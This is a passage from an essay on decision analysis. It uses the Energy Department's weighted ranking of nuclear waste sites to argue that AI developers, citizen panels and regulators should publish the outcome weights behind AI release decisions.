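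Because the weights were explicit, anyone who read the analysis could see that cost drove the ranking, replace the managers' values with others, and calculate how much the values would have to change to justify Hanford. Readers could have done none of this if the department had only announced that it had "considered safety, cost and the environment". But the secretary did not have to follow the weights, and since four managers had chosen them, people in the affected states had little reason to accept them as their own. In 1987 Congress ended the comparison by limiting further study to Yucca Mountain.

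### Publishing the weights behind an AI release

An AI developer should publish its exchange rates before it scores the options, so that it can't adjust them to favour the option it prefers. If it later overrides the result, it should state which rate it changed and by how much, or name the consequence that the score left out. The department's point about varied rock would meet this standard, but to set cost aside, it would have to state a new exchange rate.

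Publishing forecasts is harder than publishing the weights a developer assigns to outcomes, since a detailed estimate of how criminals might misuse a model could help them do it. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a developer counts a death as $10 million. The developer could therefore publish all its outcome weights and give the sensitive forecasts to independent reviewers, who should see every option and be free to change the estimates. The waste board's review did not fully meet these conditions.

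The weights should also come from more than one group. Suppose the developer's staff judge lasting control to be as bad as 500,000 deaths, while a panel of citizens that has heard the evidence judges it to be as bad as three million. With the other rates unchanged, the staff would choose vetted access and the citizens would choose general release. Publishing both results would show that they disagree about how bad lasting control is, which further safety tests wouldn't settle. Both groups would still rank internal use last, so a developer that kept the model to itself would have to justify that choice as fully as the energy department had to justify its decisions over Hanford.

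A regulator has a better claim than the developer to set the rate for the remaining choice, because voters can eventually replace the politicians who oversee the regulator and because its rate would apply to every company. The regulator should explain any departure from the citizens' answer. The argument for giving it the final decision is much weaker if the government would control the model, since the government would then be deciding how much weight to give its own power. In that case, a legislature or a court should be able to overrule the regulator.
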